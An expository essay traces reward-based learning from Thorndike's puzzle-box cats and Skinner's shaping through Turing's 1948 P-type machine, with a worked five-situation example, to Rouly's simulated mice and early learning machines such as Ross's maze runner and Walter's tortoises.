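# Reward-based learning in AI, from Turing's proposals to agents that maximise expected reward

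## What learning from reward means and its roots in animal psychology

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and then receiving a number, called the reward, that measures how good the outcome was. Researchers have used it to build programs that play backgammon and Go, and more recently to train language models. The idea is older than computers and comes from experiments on how animals learn.

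A woman starts a new job and can get there by bus or by bicycle. Each morning she checks the weather, picks one, and sees whether she arrives early or late. After some weeks, she is in the habit of cycling on dry days and taking the bus on wet ones. She learned this from her arrival times, without anyone telling her which choice was right.

She is the agent, the part of a system that receives observations, chooses actions and learns. The environment is everything she acts on and receives observations and rewards from, here the roads, the weather and the bus company. An observation is what she perceives on a particular morning, such as a grey sky and a wet pavement. From it she forms a state, the description of the current situation on which she bases her choice. "Wet" may be enough, but if the Monday bus is always full, a better state would include the day of the week. Her actions are taking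 the bus and taking the bicycle. Her reward is the number of minutes she has to spare when she reaches her desk, counted as negative when she is late. Her policy is the rule by which she picks an action in each state. It may involve chance, as in "on dry days, cycle nine times out of ten".

In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) count everything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. The commuter's legs and lungs are therefore part of the environment, and so is the process that computes her reward, even if it runs inside her head. The reward defines the task, they argue, so the agent must not be able to set it as it likes.

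Rewards vary from day to day, so the agent has to compare averages. Suppose that on wet days the bus gets a commuter to work 10 minutes early on eight mornings out of ten and 15 minutes late on the other two. If her reward is the number of minutes she arrives early, with minutes late counted as negative, the bus has an expected reward of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−15) = 8 − 3 = 5. The bicycle always gets her there 4 minutes early, so its expected reward is 4. The bus is therefore the better choice, even though only the bus ever makes her late. This result depends on how the reward is defined. If being late matters more to her than the minutes lost, and she scores a late morning at −60, the expected reward for the bus falls to 8 − 12 = −4 and the bicycle becomes the better choice.

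She does not know the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so she can only average the rewards she has had, and after a few trips that average can mislead her. Three bus rides that brought 10, −15 and 10 average about 1.7, which would make the bus look worse than the bicycle. Over many rides the average settles near 5.

### Feedback that evaluates and feedback that instructs

Suppose now that a colleague who has made the trip for years tells her to take the bus when it rains. Supervised learning depends on this kind of information, because the system learns from examples that show the correct output, such as photographs labelled with the object they contain. Sutton and Barto call such feedback instructive and contrast it with the evaluative feedback that a reward gives. Instructive feedback gives the correct action whatever the learner did, while evaluative feedback depends entirely on what the learner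 did. From a score of 4 for the bicycle, she can't tell whether the bus would have brought 10 or −15 that morning.

The commuter therefore has to take the bus to learn about it from rewards, perhaps many times, and some of those mornings will go badly. Trying actions that do not currently look best, in order to learn about them, is called exploration. Pure supervised learning avoids the bad outcomes of exploration because the learner is given the same label whether its own guess was right or wrong.

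Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a retrospective article that shares the textbook's title, compares the source of the reward to a film critic. The critic's rating may reflect a comparison with a better film that the director should have made, or just a general dissatisfaction, with no idea of how to fix the film. Barto adds that the critic could even judge the film by its effect on somebody else, without having seen it. This kind of feedback is very useful in a learning system because someone can score an arm movement while knowing nothing about the nerve signals that produced it.

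Using rewards, a person can train a system to do things they could not have specified, provided they can tell a good result from a bad one. The drawback for the system is that a low reward does not show which of its actions to change.

The phrase "trial and error" has caused some confusion. In supervised learning, an error is the gap between the output a system gave and the output it should have given, so computing it requires knowing the right output. Trial-and-error learning doesn't require that knowledge. Barto thinks "error" is the wrong word in the phrase and would prefer "evaluation" or perhaps "test".

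### Thorndike's puzzle boxes

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike brought experiments to the study of this kind of learning. He distrusted the animal stories that writers of his day relied on. He complained that a dog finding its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers became an anecdote, while nobody reported the many dogs that got lost. In a monograph of 1898, reprinted in *Animal Intelligence* (Thorndike, 1911), he replaced such stories with tests that anyone could repeat.

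Thorndike used twelve cats, most of them under a year old, three small dogs and a number of chicks. He shut a hungry cat in a box about 20 inches long, with food visible outside. The cat could open the door by some simple act, such as pulling a wire loop at the front in box A, or turning a wooden button or pressing a lever in other boxes. Box K required three separate acts. Thorndike timed how long the cat took. It ate if it got out, but if it was still inside after some minutes, he removed it without feeding it. He then put it back in and repeated the trial until the time was short and steady.

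The cats clawed, bit and squeezed at everything in the box, sometimes for eight or ten minutes without a break, until a paw happened to catch the loop. Thorndike's cat 12 went through box A 24 times. Its first escape took 160 seconds, the next three took 30, 90 and 60, and the last took 7. Its average times over successive groups of six trials were about 64, 20, 10 and 7 seconds, falling steeply and unevenly at first and then flattening out. In Thorndike's account, the pleasure of getting out "stamped in" the successful impulse, while the useless ones gradually dropped away.

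He also argued from the shape of the curve that the cats were not reasoning. If a cat had worked out what the loop did, its escape times should have dropped suddenly and stayed low. He allowed that a very simple act might produce such a drop without any reasoning, but in scores of records he found none for complicated acts. Two cats even failed to open a thumb latch they had already opened several times. This is good evidence against sudden insight in these boxes, but weaker evidence about what cats can do in general, because in at least one box the string ran outside, where the cat could not see it, and the cat had little information for working out the mechanism.

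Box Z had no mechanism, so Thorndike opened it himself whenever the cat happened to lick itself. Although licking has nothing to do with opening a door, the cats soon learned to lick themselves as soon as he put them in. The lick then shrank to a quick turn of the head with one or two movements of the tongue, and Thorndike admitted that he did not know why.

Thorndike summarised these results in what he called the law of effect. According to this law, when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those accompanied or soon followed by satisfaction become more strongly connected to that situation, so the animal is more likely to repeat them when the situation recurs. Responses that bring discomfort become less strongly connected and less likely. Greater satisfaction or discomfort produces a larger change. The law holds "other things being equal", and these other things include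 how often the animal has made the response and how closely the satisfaction follows it.

Thorndike defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. One can therefore find out what satisfies an animal only by watching how it behaves. Thorndike added that what satisfies an animal need not be good for it, and gave overeating and alcohol as human examples.

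The law of effect has two parts, which Sutton and Barto describe as search and memory, and reinforcement learning needs both. The animal searches by trying various acts and keeping those with good consequences, and it remembers the situation in which each one worked. Natural selection has only the first part, since it sorts variants but does not link acts to situations. Supervised learning links outputs to situations but does not need to search, because the labels supply the answers.

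### What Pavlov, Hull and Skinner added

The field takes its principle from Thorndike, but the word "reinforcement" came from a different line of work. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov sounded a metronome shortly before giving a dog food, and after several repetitions the dog salivated at the sound alone. The food arrived whatever the dog did, so it gave no feedback on the dog's behaviour, and the dog learned to predict it. According to Sutton and Barto, the term first appeared in the context of animal learning in the 1927 English translation of Pavlov's monograph, where it meant the strengthening of a pattern of behaviour by a stimulus that arrives at the right time relative to another stimulus or to a response.

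Clark Hull, writing mainly in the 1940s, tried to explain why a reward is rewarding. In his drive theory, a bodily need such as hunger produces a drive, and an event reinforces the response before it by reducing that drive. Food should therefore reinforce a hungry rat's responses but have little effect on a full rat's. In the terms above, the reward depends on the state, which may include conditions inside the animal's or robot's body. Hull's theory also included random variation in an animal's responses, which he called "behavioral oscillation", and secondary reinforcement, in which a stimulus that regularly precedes a reward comes to act as a reward itself.

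Thorndike's trials ended each time the cat got out, whereas B. F. Skinner left a rat or pigeon in a chamber for long periods with a lever or key that delivered food according to a fixed rule, and recorded how often the animal pressed it. He called such behaviour operant, because it operates on the environment. He also showed how to teach an animal an act it would never produce by itself, a method he called shaping. When he and his colleagues wanted a pigeon to bowl by swiping a ball with its beak, they waited a long time for a swipe to reward, but none came. So they rewarded the bird first for looking at the ball and then for closer and closer approximations to a swipe, and within minutes it was knocking the ball off the walls. Skinner was late to acknowledge his large debt to Thorndike. Hearst (1999), in *After the Puzzle Boxes*, quotes a 1939 letter in which Skinner told Thorndike that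 he had been "merely carrying on your puzzle box experiments".

### How the law fared

Thorndike was among the first to revise his own law. Around 1930 he ran new experiments and announced, "I was wrong." As Hearst recounts, young chicks chose among three alleys, one leading to a minute of freedom, food and company, and the other two to 30 seconds alone in a small space. Reward made a choice more likely, but punishment seemed to do little. Tests in which people heard "right" or "wrong" after each answer gave the same result. Thorndike withdrew the half of the law that dealt with discomfort.

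The tests do not really support such a strong conclusion. The chicks' punishment, half a minute alone, was mild compared with their reward, a minute of food and company. After a punishment the chicks were often reluctant to enter any alley, and Thorndike excluded those trials, which must have hidden some of the effect. The tests on people have a different flaw, which is that "wrong" gives less information than "right". If there are ten possible answers, "wrong" still leaves nine. Skinner at first agreed with Thorndike about punishment, but later accepted that severe enough punishment could weaken behaviour quite effectively.

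A deeper objection was that animals also learn things that reward has not reinforced. Sutton and Barto describe an experiment that Blodgett published in 1929, in which rats ran a maze without food and appeared to learn little. Once food appeared in the goal box, they quickly caught up with rats that had always found food there, so they must have been learning the layout even without food. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then removed the lever, gave the rats free pellets and made some of them sick afterwards. When the lever was returned but no longer delivered pellets, those rats pressed it less from the start. Pressing had never made them ill, so on a plain reading of the law of effect they should have pressed as much as before. Adams later found that rats pressed less in this way after 100 rewarded presses, but kept pressing regardless after 500.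 These results suggest that the law of effect describes habits well but doesn't account for everything animals learn.

Psychologists had largely turned away from Skinner's approach by the 1970s, when Richard Sutton began reading the old experiments. "I was mining the psychological literature for animals," he told the journalist Ben Crair (2025, *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs*). Disputes about whether the law explains animals mattered less to an engineer, who needed only a principle that a machine could use. But reinforcement learning simplifies reward to one number, which may be positive or negative. Sutton and Barto concede that this fits poorly with the evidence that animals handle attractive and unpleasant events through different brain mechanisms.

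### The decisions a builder has to make

A cat in a puzzle box already has most of what it needs: eyes, claws, hunger, and a stock of things to try when shut in. Someone has to supply all of this to a machine. Alan Turing took up the problem in 1948, when he described a machine that a teacher would train with two signals, pleasure and pain. Anyone who builds such a learner has to settle the following questions, listed roughly in the order researchers came to them.

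1. What the machine senses and what it can do. A short list of possible actions makes learning easier, but the right action may not be on it.
2. How a reward changes its behaviour, and how much weight a single good or bad result should have.
3. How much it explores.
4. What it is to maximise: the next reward only, or the total over some longer stretch, which the field calls the return.
5. How it learns when the reward comes late. Thorndike reckoned that a cat whose door opened 500 seconds after it turned the button would almost certainly never form the habit.
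6. How it copes with more situations than it could ever meet. Backgammon alone has about 10²⁰ positions.
7. Where the reward comes from, whether from a fixed rule, a person's judgement or an automatic check.
8. How to tell whether the reward stands for what the builder wanted. The cats in box Z went on earning their release after they had all but stopped licking.

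## Turing's machine taught by pleasure and pain

On 20 February 1947, Alan Turing gave a lecture in London about the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he was designing for the National Physical Laboratory. Near the end of *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, Turing (1947) said it would probably be quite easy to program the machine to beat an average chess player, but that such a win would mean little to him. He told his audience, "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience."

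A computer of this kind keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so a program can rewrite them. Turing imagined a machine whose instructions had changed beyond recognition but which still did useful work, like a pupil who had learnt much from his master and added much more on his own. He admitted that the ability to rewrite instructions "does not get us very far". The machine would still need a way to identify which changes were improvements.

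Later that year Turing took leave to work on the question in Cambridge, and in the summer of 1948 he completed a report called *Intelligent Machinery*. He was nervous about how his superiors would receive it. Copeland (2004) recounts in *The Essential Turing* that the laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, called it a "schoolboy's essay" and thought it unsuitable for publication. Turing never published it. The report describes, among other things, the machine taught by pleasure and pain.

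### The P-type machine

Turing called this learner a P-type unorganised machine. His report also describes A-type and B-type machines, which are networks of simple units connected largely at random, but the P-type is not a network. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, describe it as a modified version of the Turing machine, the abstract computer Turing had introduced in 1936. A Turing machine is always in one of a limited number of conditions. A table determines what it does in each condition and which condition comes next, and an endless tape serves as its memory. The P-type has no tape, and its table is largely incomplete at the start.

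Turing's machine is always in one of N conditions, which he called situations and numbered from 1 to N. A table, which he called the machine's character, lists for each situation a visible act, which never changes, and one of two ways to find the next situation. Under alternative 0, the machine doubles the number of its current situation, divides by N and takes the remainder. Under alternative 1, it doubles the number and adds one before dividing. A remainder of 0 counts as situation N. If N = 5, a machine in situation 3 goes to situation 1 under alternative 0, because 6 divided by 5 leaves 1, and to situation 2 under alternative 1, because 7 divided by 5 leaves 2.

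The doubling plays no part in learning and is simply a way to give every situation two successors while keeping all the situations within reach of one another. After k steps, the 2ᵏ possible strings of 0s and 1s lead to 2ᵏ consecutive situations, so a machine with 1,000 situations can get from any one to any other in ten steps or fewer, if its choices are still open.

The teacher can influence only the choice between the two alternatives. The entry for that choice may be uncertain, tentative (a tentative 0 or a tentative 1) or definite (a definite 0 or a definite 1), and four rules govern it:

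1. If the entry for the current situation is uncertain, the machine draws 0 or 1 at random, writes the result down as tentative, and follows it.
2. If the entry is tentative or definite, the machine follows it without drawing.
3. When the teacher gives pain, every tentative entry in the table becomes uncertain again.
4. When the teacher gives pleasure, every tentative entry in the table becomes definite.

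Turing had no computer to run the machine on, so he worked it by hand, using a list of random digits prepared in advance. He suggested writing the tentative entries in pencil and the definite ones in ink.

In some situations, pleasure and pain have no effect on what the machine does. Either a memory switch inside the machine or a sense line, an input that the teacher sets to 0 or 1, determines which alternative the machine follows. Turing described the sense lines as a way for the teacher to communicate "unemotionally", separate from the two signals that change the table. The teacher can use them to steer the machine for a moment without teaching it anything.

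### A run of the five-situation machine

Turing's own small example has five situations. Pleasure and pain govern situations 1, 2 and 3, the sense line governs 4, and a memory switch governs 5. The machine shows act A in situations 1 and 4, and act B in situations 2 and 3. Suppose it starts in situation 3, with nothing yet learned and the sense line set to 1. One possible run is this:

| Moment | Situation | Act | What picks the alternative | Next situation | Teacher |
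|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | B | draws 0, now tentative | 1 | |
| 2 | 1 | A | draws 1, now tentative | 3 | |
| 3 | 3 | B | tentative 0 | 1 | |
| 4 | 1 | A | tentative 1 | 3 | pain |
| 5 | 3 | B | draws 0, now tentative | 1 | |
| 6 | 1 | A | draws 0, now tentative | 2 | |
| 7 | 2 | B | draws 0, now tentative | 4 | |
| 8 | 4 | A | sense line at 1 | 4 | |
| 9 | 4 | A | sense line at 1 | 4 | pleasure |

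By moment 3 the machine is in a loop. Both entries it needs are filled in, so it makes no more draws and would show B A B A forever. Turing's machine fell into a similar loop, and he broke it with pain. In this example, pain makes both entries uncertain, so the machine draws again. It has a one in four chance of drawing the same loop, but it draws 0 at situations 3, 1 and 2 and reaches situation 4. Pleasure then makes all three entries definite.

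The pain at moment 4 erased the entries at situations 1 and 3, although the 0 at situation 3 did no harm and appeared again in the run that led to pleasure. The rules cannot distinguish the entry that caused the pain from the other tentative entries.

Pleasure is just as indiscriminate. Suppose the teacher wanted the machine to get from situation 3 to situation 4 as quickly as possible. The machine could have done so in two steps, by taking alternative 1 at situation 3 and alternative 0 at situation 2. But the pleasure at moment 9 fixed a three-step route, and because the rules can't change a definite entry, the machine will never take the shorter one. It can also never visit situation 5 again, because the only way there from another situation was alternative 1 at situation 2.

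A teacher who sees only the acts also cannot tell at first that the machine has left its loop. The first eight acts are B A B A B A B A, and the change shows only at moment 9, when the machine repeats A. If the sense line had been at 0, the machine would have gone from situation 4 back to situation 3, and its new cycle of four situations would have produced the same alternating acts as the old cycle of two.

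### Organising a larger machine on paper

Turing wanted to know whether pleasure and pain alone could turn a P-type machine into a universal machine, one that can carry out any computation given suitable instructions and enough memory. He thought this was probably possible, but not easy, for a P-type with only its scattered memory switches, so he added an external memory. The machine's visible acts now included moving along this memory and writing a 0 or 1 on it, and a sense line carried back the symbol at the current place. He reported that he had organised such a machine into a universal one on paper.

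Turing first ran the machine under continuous pain, so that no random choice could become permanent, while he varied the sense lines. He recorded the machine's visible acts for some thousands of moments, until he could tell from them which situation it was in at any time. He then found, by further observation, which situations depended on the sense lines and the memory switches. Once he had reconstructed the table, he worked out how to fill in each uncertain entry to get the machine he wanted. He began teaching only after this, letting the machine wander and giving pain when it chose the wrong alternative and pleasure when it chose the right one.

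Turing called this method "perhaps a little disappointing" because it was not close enough to how a child would really be taught. Copeland and Proudfoot add that it required considerable intelligence from the trainer. Turing had solved the whole problem before training began, and by the last stage he knew the correct entry for every situation that mattered, so he could have written the entries in directly. The experiment shows that a P-type table can hold a universal machine and that pleasure and pain signals can produce such a table. It is poor evidence that anyone could teach a P-type machine without first studying its internal workings.

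*Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) quotes Turing as saying in 1951 that it would be quite easy to arrange a machine's experiences so that they built it up into an intended form, and that this would be "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside. It does not connect the remark with the paper machine of 1948, but the description fits that machine well. In *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, from about the same time, Turing argued that a machine built merely to do well in tests would give itself away by repeating the same sort of mistake. He thought a machine that could "learn by experience" would be much more impressive.

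Turing tried teaching methods closer to a child's education, but found the work too laborious by hand. He hoped to continue once electronic computers were running. The computer would simulate both the P-type machine and a fixed "teaching policy", and he would check its progress from time to time as a kind of "inspector of schools". He never did this, and by the time he had a working computer, at the University of Manchester, his interest had moved to biological growth.

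### The child machine of 1950

Turing returned to the subject in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced his test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. He estimated that a program able to do well in the test would need no more than about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so about sixty people working at that rate might finish it in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He therefore proposed to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then to educate it. He presumed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program.

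Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would try to teach it, then build another and see whether it learned better or worse. Turing compared this process with evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because the experimenter could look for the cause of a weakness and choose a change to address it.

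Turing again proposed teaching the machine by rewards and punishments. It had to be built so that a punishment signal made the events shortly before it unlikely to be repeated, while a reward signal made the events that had led up to it more likely. This is very nearly Thorndike's law of effect, although Turing added that his definitions did not presuppose any feelings in the machine. The rule also allows more gradual learning than the P-type's, because a reward can raise a probability a little, whereas in the P-type a single pleasure makes an alternative certain.

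In 1950 Turing said that he had taught one such child machine a few things, but by a method "too unorthodox for the experiment to be considered really successful". Copeland and Proudfoot identify the machine as a P-type machine. On their reading, this was the second time Turing had judged his own result unfavourably.

Turing expected some readers to find the idea of a learning machine paradoxical. If a machine's rules completely describe how it will behave, whatever happens to it, it seems that learning cannot change them. He replied that the rules that change are less sweeping and are meant to hold only for a time. In the P-type, for example, only the entries in the table change, while the four rules for drawing, following, erasing and fixing them stay the same.

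He also thought that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was happening inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the user tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. The paper machine of 1948 was also unusual by this standard, because Turing could teach it only after he understood almost everything that was happening inside it.

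### The use of chance

Turing recommended a random element in any learning machine. He regarded learning as a search for behaviour that would satisfy the teacher, and thought random search was probably better than systematic search when many kinds of behaviour would do so. He gave the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can try each number in turn from 51, or pick numbers at random until one works.

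The example supports Turing's case less well than he suggested. The only number in the range with the property is 81, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. A systematic search reaches it on the 31st try, while a random search that keeps no record, and so may repeat numbers, takes 149 tries on average. Turing conceded that repeats matter little only if there are several solutions.

His argument is much stronger if the solutions are arranged differently. If thirty of the numbers had the property and all were above 150, a systematic search from 51 would fail a hundred times before its first success, while random picks would succeed after about five tries on average. Turing assumed that good behaviour is common but that nobody knows where to find it.

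The P-type machine chooses at random only where an entry is uncertain, and it keeps each choice until pain removes it. If it receives neither pleasure nor pain, it soon stops exploring and repeats its first random choices.

### How much a teacher can convey by reward

Turing held that rewards and punishments could at best be part of the teaching. He argued that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil is roughly no more than the total number of rewards and punishments.

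One yes-or-no signal can distinguish two possibilities, two signals can distinguish four, and k signals can distinguish 2ᵏ. A table of 1,000 entries, each with two possible values, can be filled in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, so a teacher who must be able to produce any one of them needs at least 1,000 yes-or-no signals.

The P-type uses about twice that number even under ideal conditions, in which the teacher knows every correct entry and judges each draw at once. Each draw has a one-in-two chance of being right, and after a wrong one, pain makes the entry uncertain and the machine draws again. On average it takes two draws to get an entry right, and each draw needs a signal, so 1,000 entries take about 2,000 signals. Turing could have halved this with a rule that pain replaces a tentative entry with the opposite one and makes it definite. Each entry would then need only one signal, because ruling out one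 of two alternatives identifies the correct one.

That rule would have worked badly for a teacher who judges only the overall result, since it would also have permanently reversed the correct entries. But even if pain instead made the machine draw all 1,000 entries again, and pleasure came only when all of them were right at once, the machine would need about 10³⁰¹ attempts on average.

Turing's qualifier "roughly speaking" matters because one pain and one pleasure were enough to settle three entries in the run of the five-situation machine. This was partly luck, since a machine draws three 0s in a row only one time in eight. The teacher also conveyed information by doing nothing, because it could choose between pain, pleasure and silence at every moment. The limit holds for a teacher who needs particular behaviour and can give only a certain number of yes-or-no answers, but a lucky machine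 can still learn faster.

Turing gave the example of a child who learns to recite the poem "Casabianca" by guessing the text, as in Twenty Questions, and receives a blow for every "no". He wrote that the child "would probably feel very sore indeed". If all 26 letters were equally likely, identifying each one would take at least 4.7 yes-or-no questions on average. A text of 1,000 letters would then take about 4,700 questions, and since well-chosen questions get "no" half the time, the child would receive some 2,350 blows. The same arithmetic applies to the pass-or-fail rewards that developers now use to train language models.

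Turing's remedy was to add "unemotional" channels, as he had with the sense lines. The teacher would use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders in some language, then give orders through the unemotional channels. He sketched how this might work in a machine with built-in logic. The teacher says "Do your homework now", and the machine stores as a fact that the teacher said so. If it also holds that everything the teacher says is true, it can infer the order and act on it. Turing expected this to greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments needed.

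### Rouly's simulated mice

For half a century hardly anyone took up Turing's suggestion of running a P-type machine on a computer. Late publication and printing errors cannot have helped. *Intelligent Machinery* first appeared in a collection in 1968, and Copeland lists several mistakes in the 1969 reprint. Two of them affect the description of the P-type. The reprint omits the tentative 1 from the list of possible entries, and it prints 0 instead of U, Turing's symbol for "uncertain", in the account of how he filled in the table.

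Rouly describes three implementations in *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines*, two from a 2000 thesis and one from a 2007 paper. In the earliest, a simulated mouse lived in an enclosure with four feeding stations, only one active at a time. The mouse could smell and touch but not see. It had to follow the smell to the active station and put its nose over the food, or starve.

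Rouly ran 255 mice that could smell the food and steer towards it but had no learning machinery. None of them survived. Another 255 had the same sense of smell and a P-type learner. Most of these also failed, and several did slightly better. Three did very well and were still alive after about 20,000 moves, when Rouly ran out of time and had to stop them. The average life in the learning group was 2,870 moves, with a standard deviation of 1,819. Rouly examined the three survivors' tables and found that they had learned to stay near the food and not to explore.

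Rouly argues that the three lived too long for chance to explain it, since their lifetimes were more than six standard deviations above the average. (By the published figures, they were more than nine.) This is less conclusive than it sounds, because standard deviations give reliable odds when results cluster evenly around an average, and here most mice died early while a few went on indefinitely. A learner that keeps whatever first brings it pleasure would produce this pattern, because a few mice would by luck find a habit that feeds them and keep it for good, while the others would settle on one that doesn't. The comparison with the control group does show that learning helped some mice, but with only three clear successes in 255, it was not a dependable method.

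Rouly's method also differed somewhat from Turing's. Rouly left out the memory switches and added a library of ready-made behaviours suited to a mouse, so the machine did not have to build them out of arbitrary acts. Following Hull, Rouly counted a fall in a drive such as hunger as pleasure, so the simulated body supplied the signals instead of a human teacher. Rouly also added a queue that held a sequence of tentative behaviours until they led to pleasure or pain. Since the control mice had none of the learning machinery, the experiment cannot show how much of the survivors' success came from Turing's rules and how much from these additions.

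In the other implementations, a P-type controller drove a small robot rodent that had to find its own battery charger, and a group of four P-type machines controlled each of 30 simulated predators and prey in a maze. In an informal trial, Rouly gave new mice the tables of dead ones, and the heirs of the more successful mice seemed to survive better. Overall, Rouly judges the P-type to be "little more than a gradient follower or a hill-climber", a device that keeps a change if things improve and drops it if they get worse.

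### How far this is reinforcement learning

Later writers have often credited Turing with the idea of reinforcement learning. *Evolving A-Type Artificial Neural Networks* (2011) and *Evolutionary Turing in the Context of Evolutionary Machines* (2013) both class his P-type work as an investigation into it, and *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) lists it among the ideas that the 1948 report introduced. In *Towards Common-Sense Reasoning via Conditional Simulation* (2012), Freer, Roy and Tenenbaum go further and find the essence of supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning in Turing's proposals.

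There is a good case for crediting Turing with an early form of reward-based learning. His P-type machine tries alternatives, receives a signal that evaluates what it did, and records what to do in each situation in a table, which serves as its policy. It combines search with memory, as the law of effect requires. The rules also work when the teacher doesn't know the correct table entries, although Turing did not teach his universal machine that way.

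A "situation" in a P-type machine is a position in the machine's own table, and only the sense lines connect it to the outside world. It is therefore different from a state like the commuter's wet morning, and Rouly gives this as a reason for calling the likeness to reinforcement learning only qualitative.

A P-type machine has no measure of how much pleasure or pain an action brings. For example, on wet mornings the commuter's bus is early eight times out of ten and otherwise late, while her bicycle is always early. Suppose that she learns as a P-type machine does, with pleasure for arriving early and pain for arriving late. In half of her draws she picks the bicycle, arrives early, and that choice becomes permanent. In the other half she picks the bus, and that choice becomes permanent eight times out of ten. Of every ten draws, on average, five fix the bicycle, four fix the bus and one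 leads to a new draw, so she ends up on the bus with probability 4/9, or about 44 per cent.

That figure doesn't change with how much she minds being late, although the better choice does. Pleasure and pain of fixed size cannot represent how much she minds. The machine also keeps no totals or averages, so it cannot estimate how good either choice is or weigh a small reward now against a larger one later. It stops at the first arrangement that earns pleasure, so it doesn't maximise anything.

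Copeland and Proudfoot judge that Turing's experiments, as a search for ways of teaching a machine, "were not a success". In their view, later researchers succeeded by using weights. These are numbers inside the learner that each piece of training raises or lowers by a small amount, so behaviour can move smoothly towards what the trainer wants, whereas a P-type entry can only change abruptly. Barto counts Turing's design among the earliest ideas about the possibility of artificial intelligence, but says that Turing "did little to develop this idea". The design also had little influence. Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley did not know of Turing's work when they simulated learning networks on a computer in 1954.

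Turing seems to have seen the problem with permanent entries. In his 1948 report he first defined pleasure-pain systems in general terms, in a passage that Freer and colleagues quote, and allowed pain to disturb even features of the machine that had become fixed. The P-type was one such system, but its rules did not allow this. Two years later he remarked that learned processes do not produce a completely certain result, because "if they did they could not be unlearnt".

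## Building early machines that sensed, acted and were judged

Turing's P-type machine existed only on paper, and its only inputs were the settings of its sense lines and its teacher's pleasure and pain signals. For a machine to learn in a room, a maze or a game, its builder also has to choose what it senses, what it can do, and who or what judges the result. Engineers and psychologists had been making these choices in hardware since the early 1930s. They often used mazes, because a dead end is an obvious failure that no teacher has to point out.

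### Mazes, magnets and a mechanical tortoise

Sutton and Barto think a machine built by the American Thomas Ross in 1933 may have been the first to learn by trial and error. A photograph in *Maze Learning Machine* shows its feeler following the slots of a comb-shaped maze. According to History-Computer's *Who was Thomas Ross?*, a motor-driven arm explored five parallel paths in turn, and switches stored the path that worked.

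Two years later Ross and the psychologist Stevenson Smith built a three-wheeled machine that could learn a maze. Cordeschi (1991), in *The Discovery of the Artificial*, describes how it ran through twelve Y-shaped junctions, each with one blind branch. On its first run it entered every blind branch, backed out, and recorded each result on one of twelve tabs around a turning disk. The disk made one full turn per run, so on the second run the tabs steered the machine past every blind branch. According to a press report reproduced in *Mechanical Rat Finds Way in Maze*, Smith could not yet name a practical use for the machine, but he thought it might teach students, and even psychologists, something about learning. Ross wanted to test psychologists' theories of thought by building machines that followed them and comparing the machines with living creatures.

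The device succeeded quickly largely because of the maze. Twelve junctions with two branches each allow 2¹² = 4,096 routes, and a learner that found out only at the end whether its route was right would have to try about 2,000 on average. Ross's machine met a dead end soon after each wrong turn, so it could correct each choice separately and make at most twelve mistakes. Cordeschi says that the blind branches lay to the right. In that case, a machine with no memory could have done as well by always turning left.

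Ross's tabs recorded a result once, permanently. In 1935 the psychologist Douglas Ellson built a machine that learned more gradually, following Clark Hull's theory of trial and error. A pendulum hung among three electromagnets, X, Y and Z, and swung to whichever was strongest. Z represented the goal. In the figures that Cordeschi reprints, X, Y and Z began with strengths of 100, 70 and 30. Each swing to X or Y weakened that magnet by 30, so the pendulum went to X, X, Y, X and Y before it first reached Z. Each swing to Z strengthened it by 10. The wrong magnets regained some strength between rounds, as Hull's theory required, but the pendulum still needed fewer swings each time: six in the first round, then four, two and one. Ellson designed the machine to reproduce Hull's own calculations, so its resemblance to the learning curve of a cat in a puzzle box is weak evidence for Hull's theory.

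William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, let his machines loose in a furnished room. By the end of 1949 he was showing the press two "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie. Each had two senses. A photocell faced the way the front wheel pointed, and a contact closed when something pushed the shell or a slope tilted it. Two vacuum tubes connected these senses to a driving motor and a steering motor. Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots*, prints Walter's notes on how this worked:

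- In the dark the steering motor ran all the time, so the tortoise moved in loops while its photocell scanned the room.
- A moderate light stopped the steering and doubled the power to the drive, which sent the tortoise roughly towards the light.
- A very bright light started the steering again, and the tortoise veered away.
- A knock on the shell made the circuit oscillate about once a second. The tortoise butted and turned until it was clear, and during this time light had no effect on it.

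Walter wrote that the tortoise "seeks an optimum light, not a maximum". It moved towards a lamp but turned aside on the way, when the light became too bright. Because brightness falls with the square of the distance, a lamp just bright enough to attract the tortoise from four feet was four times as bright at two feet and sixteen times as bright at one foot.

The tortoise could not learn, and nobody judged its actions. Walter designed a separate learning circuit, CORA, and described the resulting learner in *A Machine that Learns*, published in Scientific American in 1951. The plain tortoise shows how much lifelike behaviour a builder can get without learning, and how easily people read too much into it. An account from Walter's institute claimed that a tortoise danced in front of a mirror because its headlamp went out whenever its photocell detected the reflection, and that this amounted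 to recognising itself. Holland points out that the surviving photographs cannot show that the headlamp caused the dance, because the tortoises carried candles on their backs to trace their paths, and the candles were bright enough to attract the photocell. Holland also found that one tortoise failed to avoid obstacles in a BBC film of the pair, and that someone had almost certainly disabled Elsie's steering before her straight run to her hutch.

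In 1952 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, demonstrated a mouse called Theseus that found its way through a maze by trial and error. Relays under the floor, rather than the mouse itself, stored the direction that had worked in each square, and magnets moved the mouse. The learning agent was therefore mostly the equipment under the maze, which used the mouse to sense and move.

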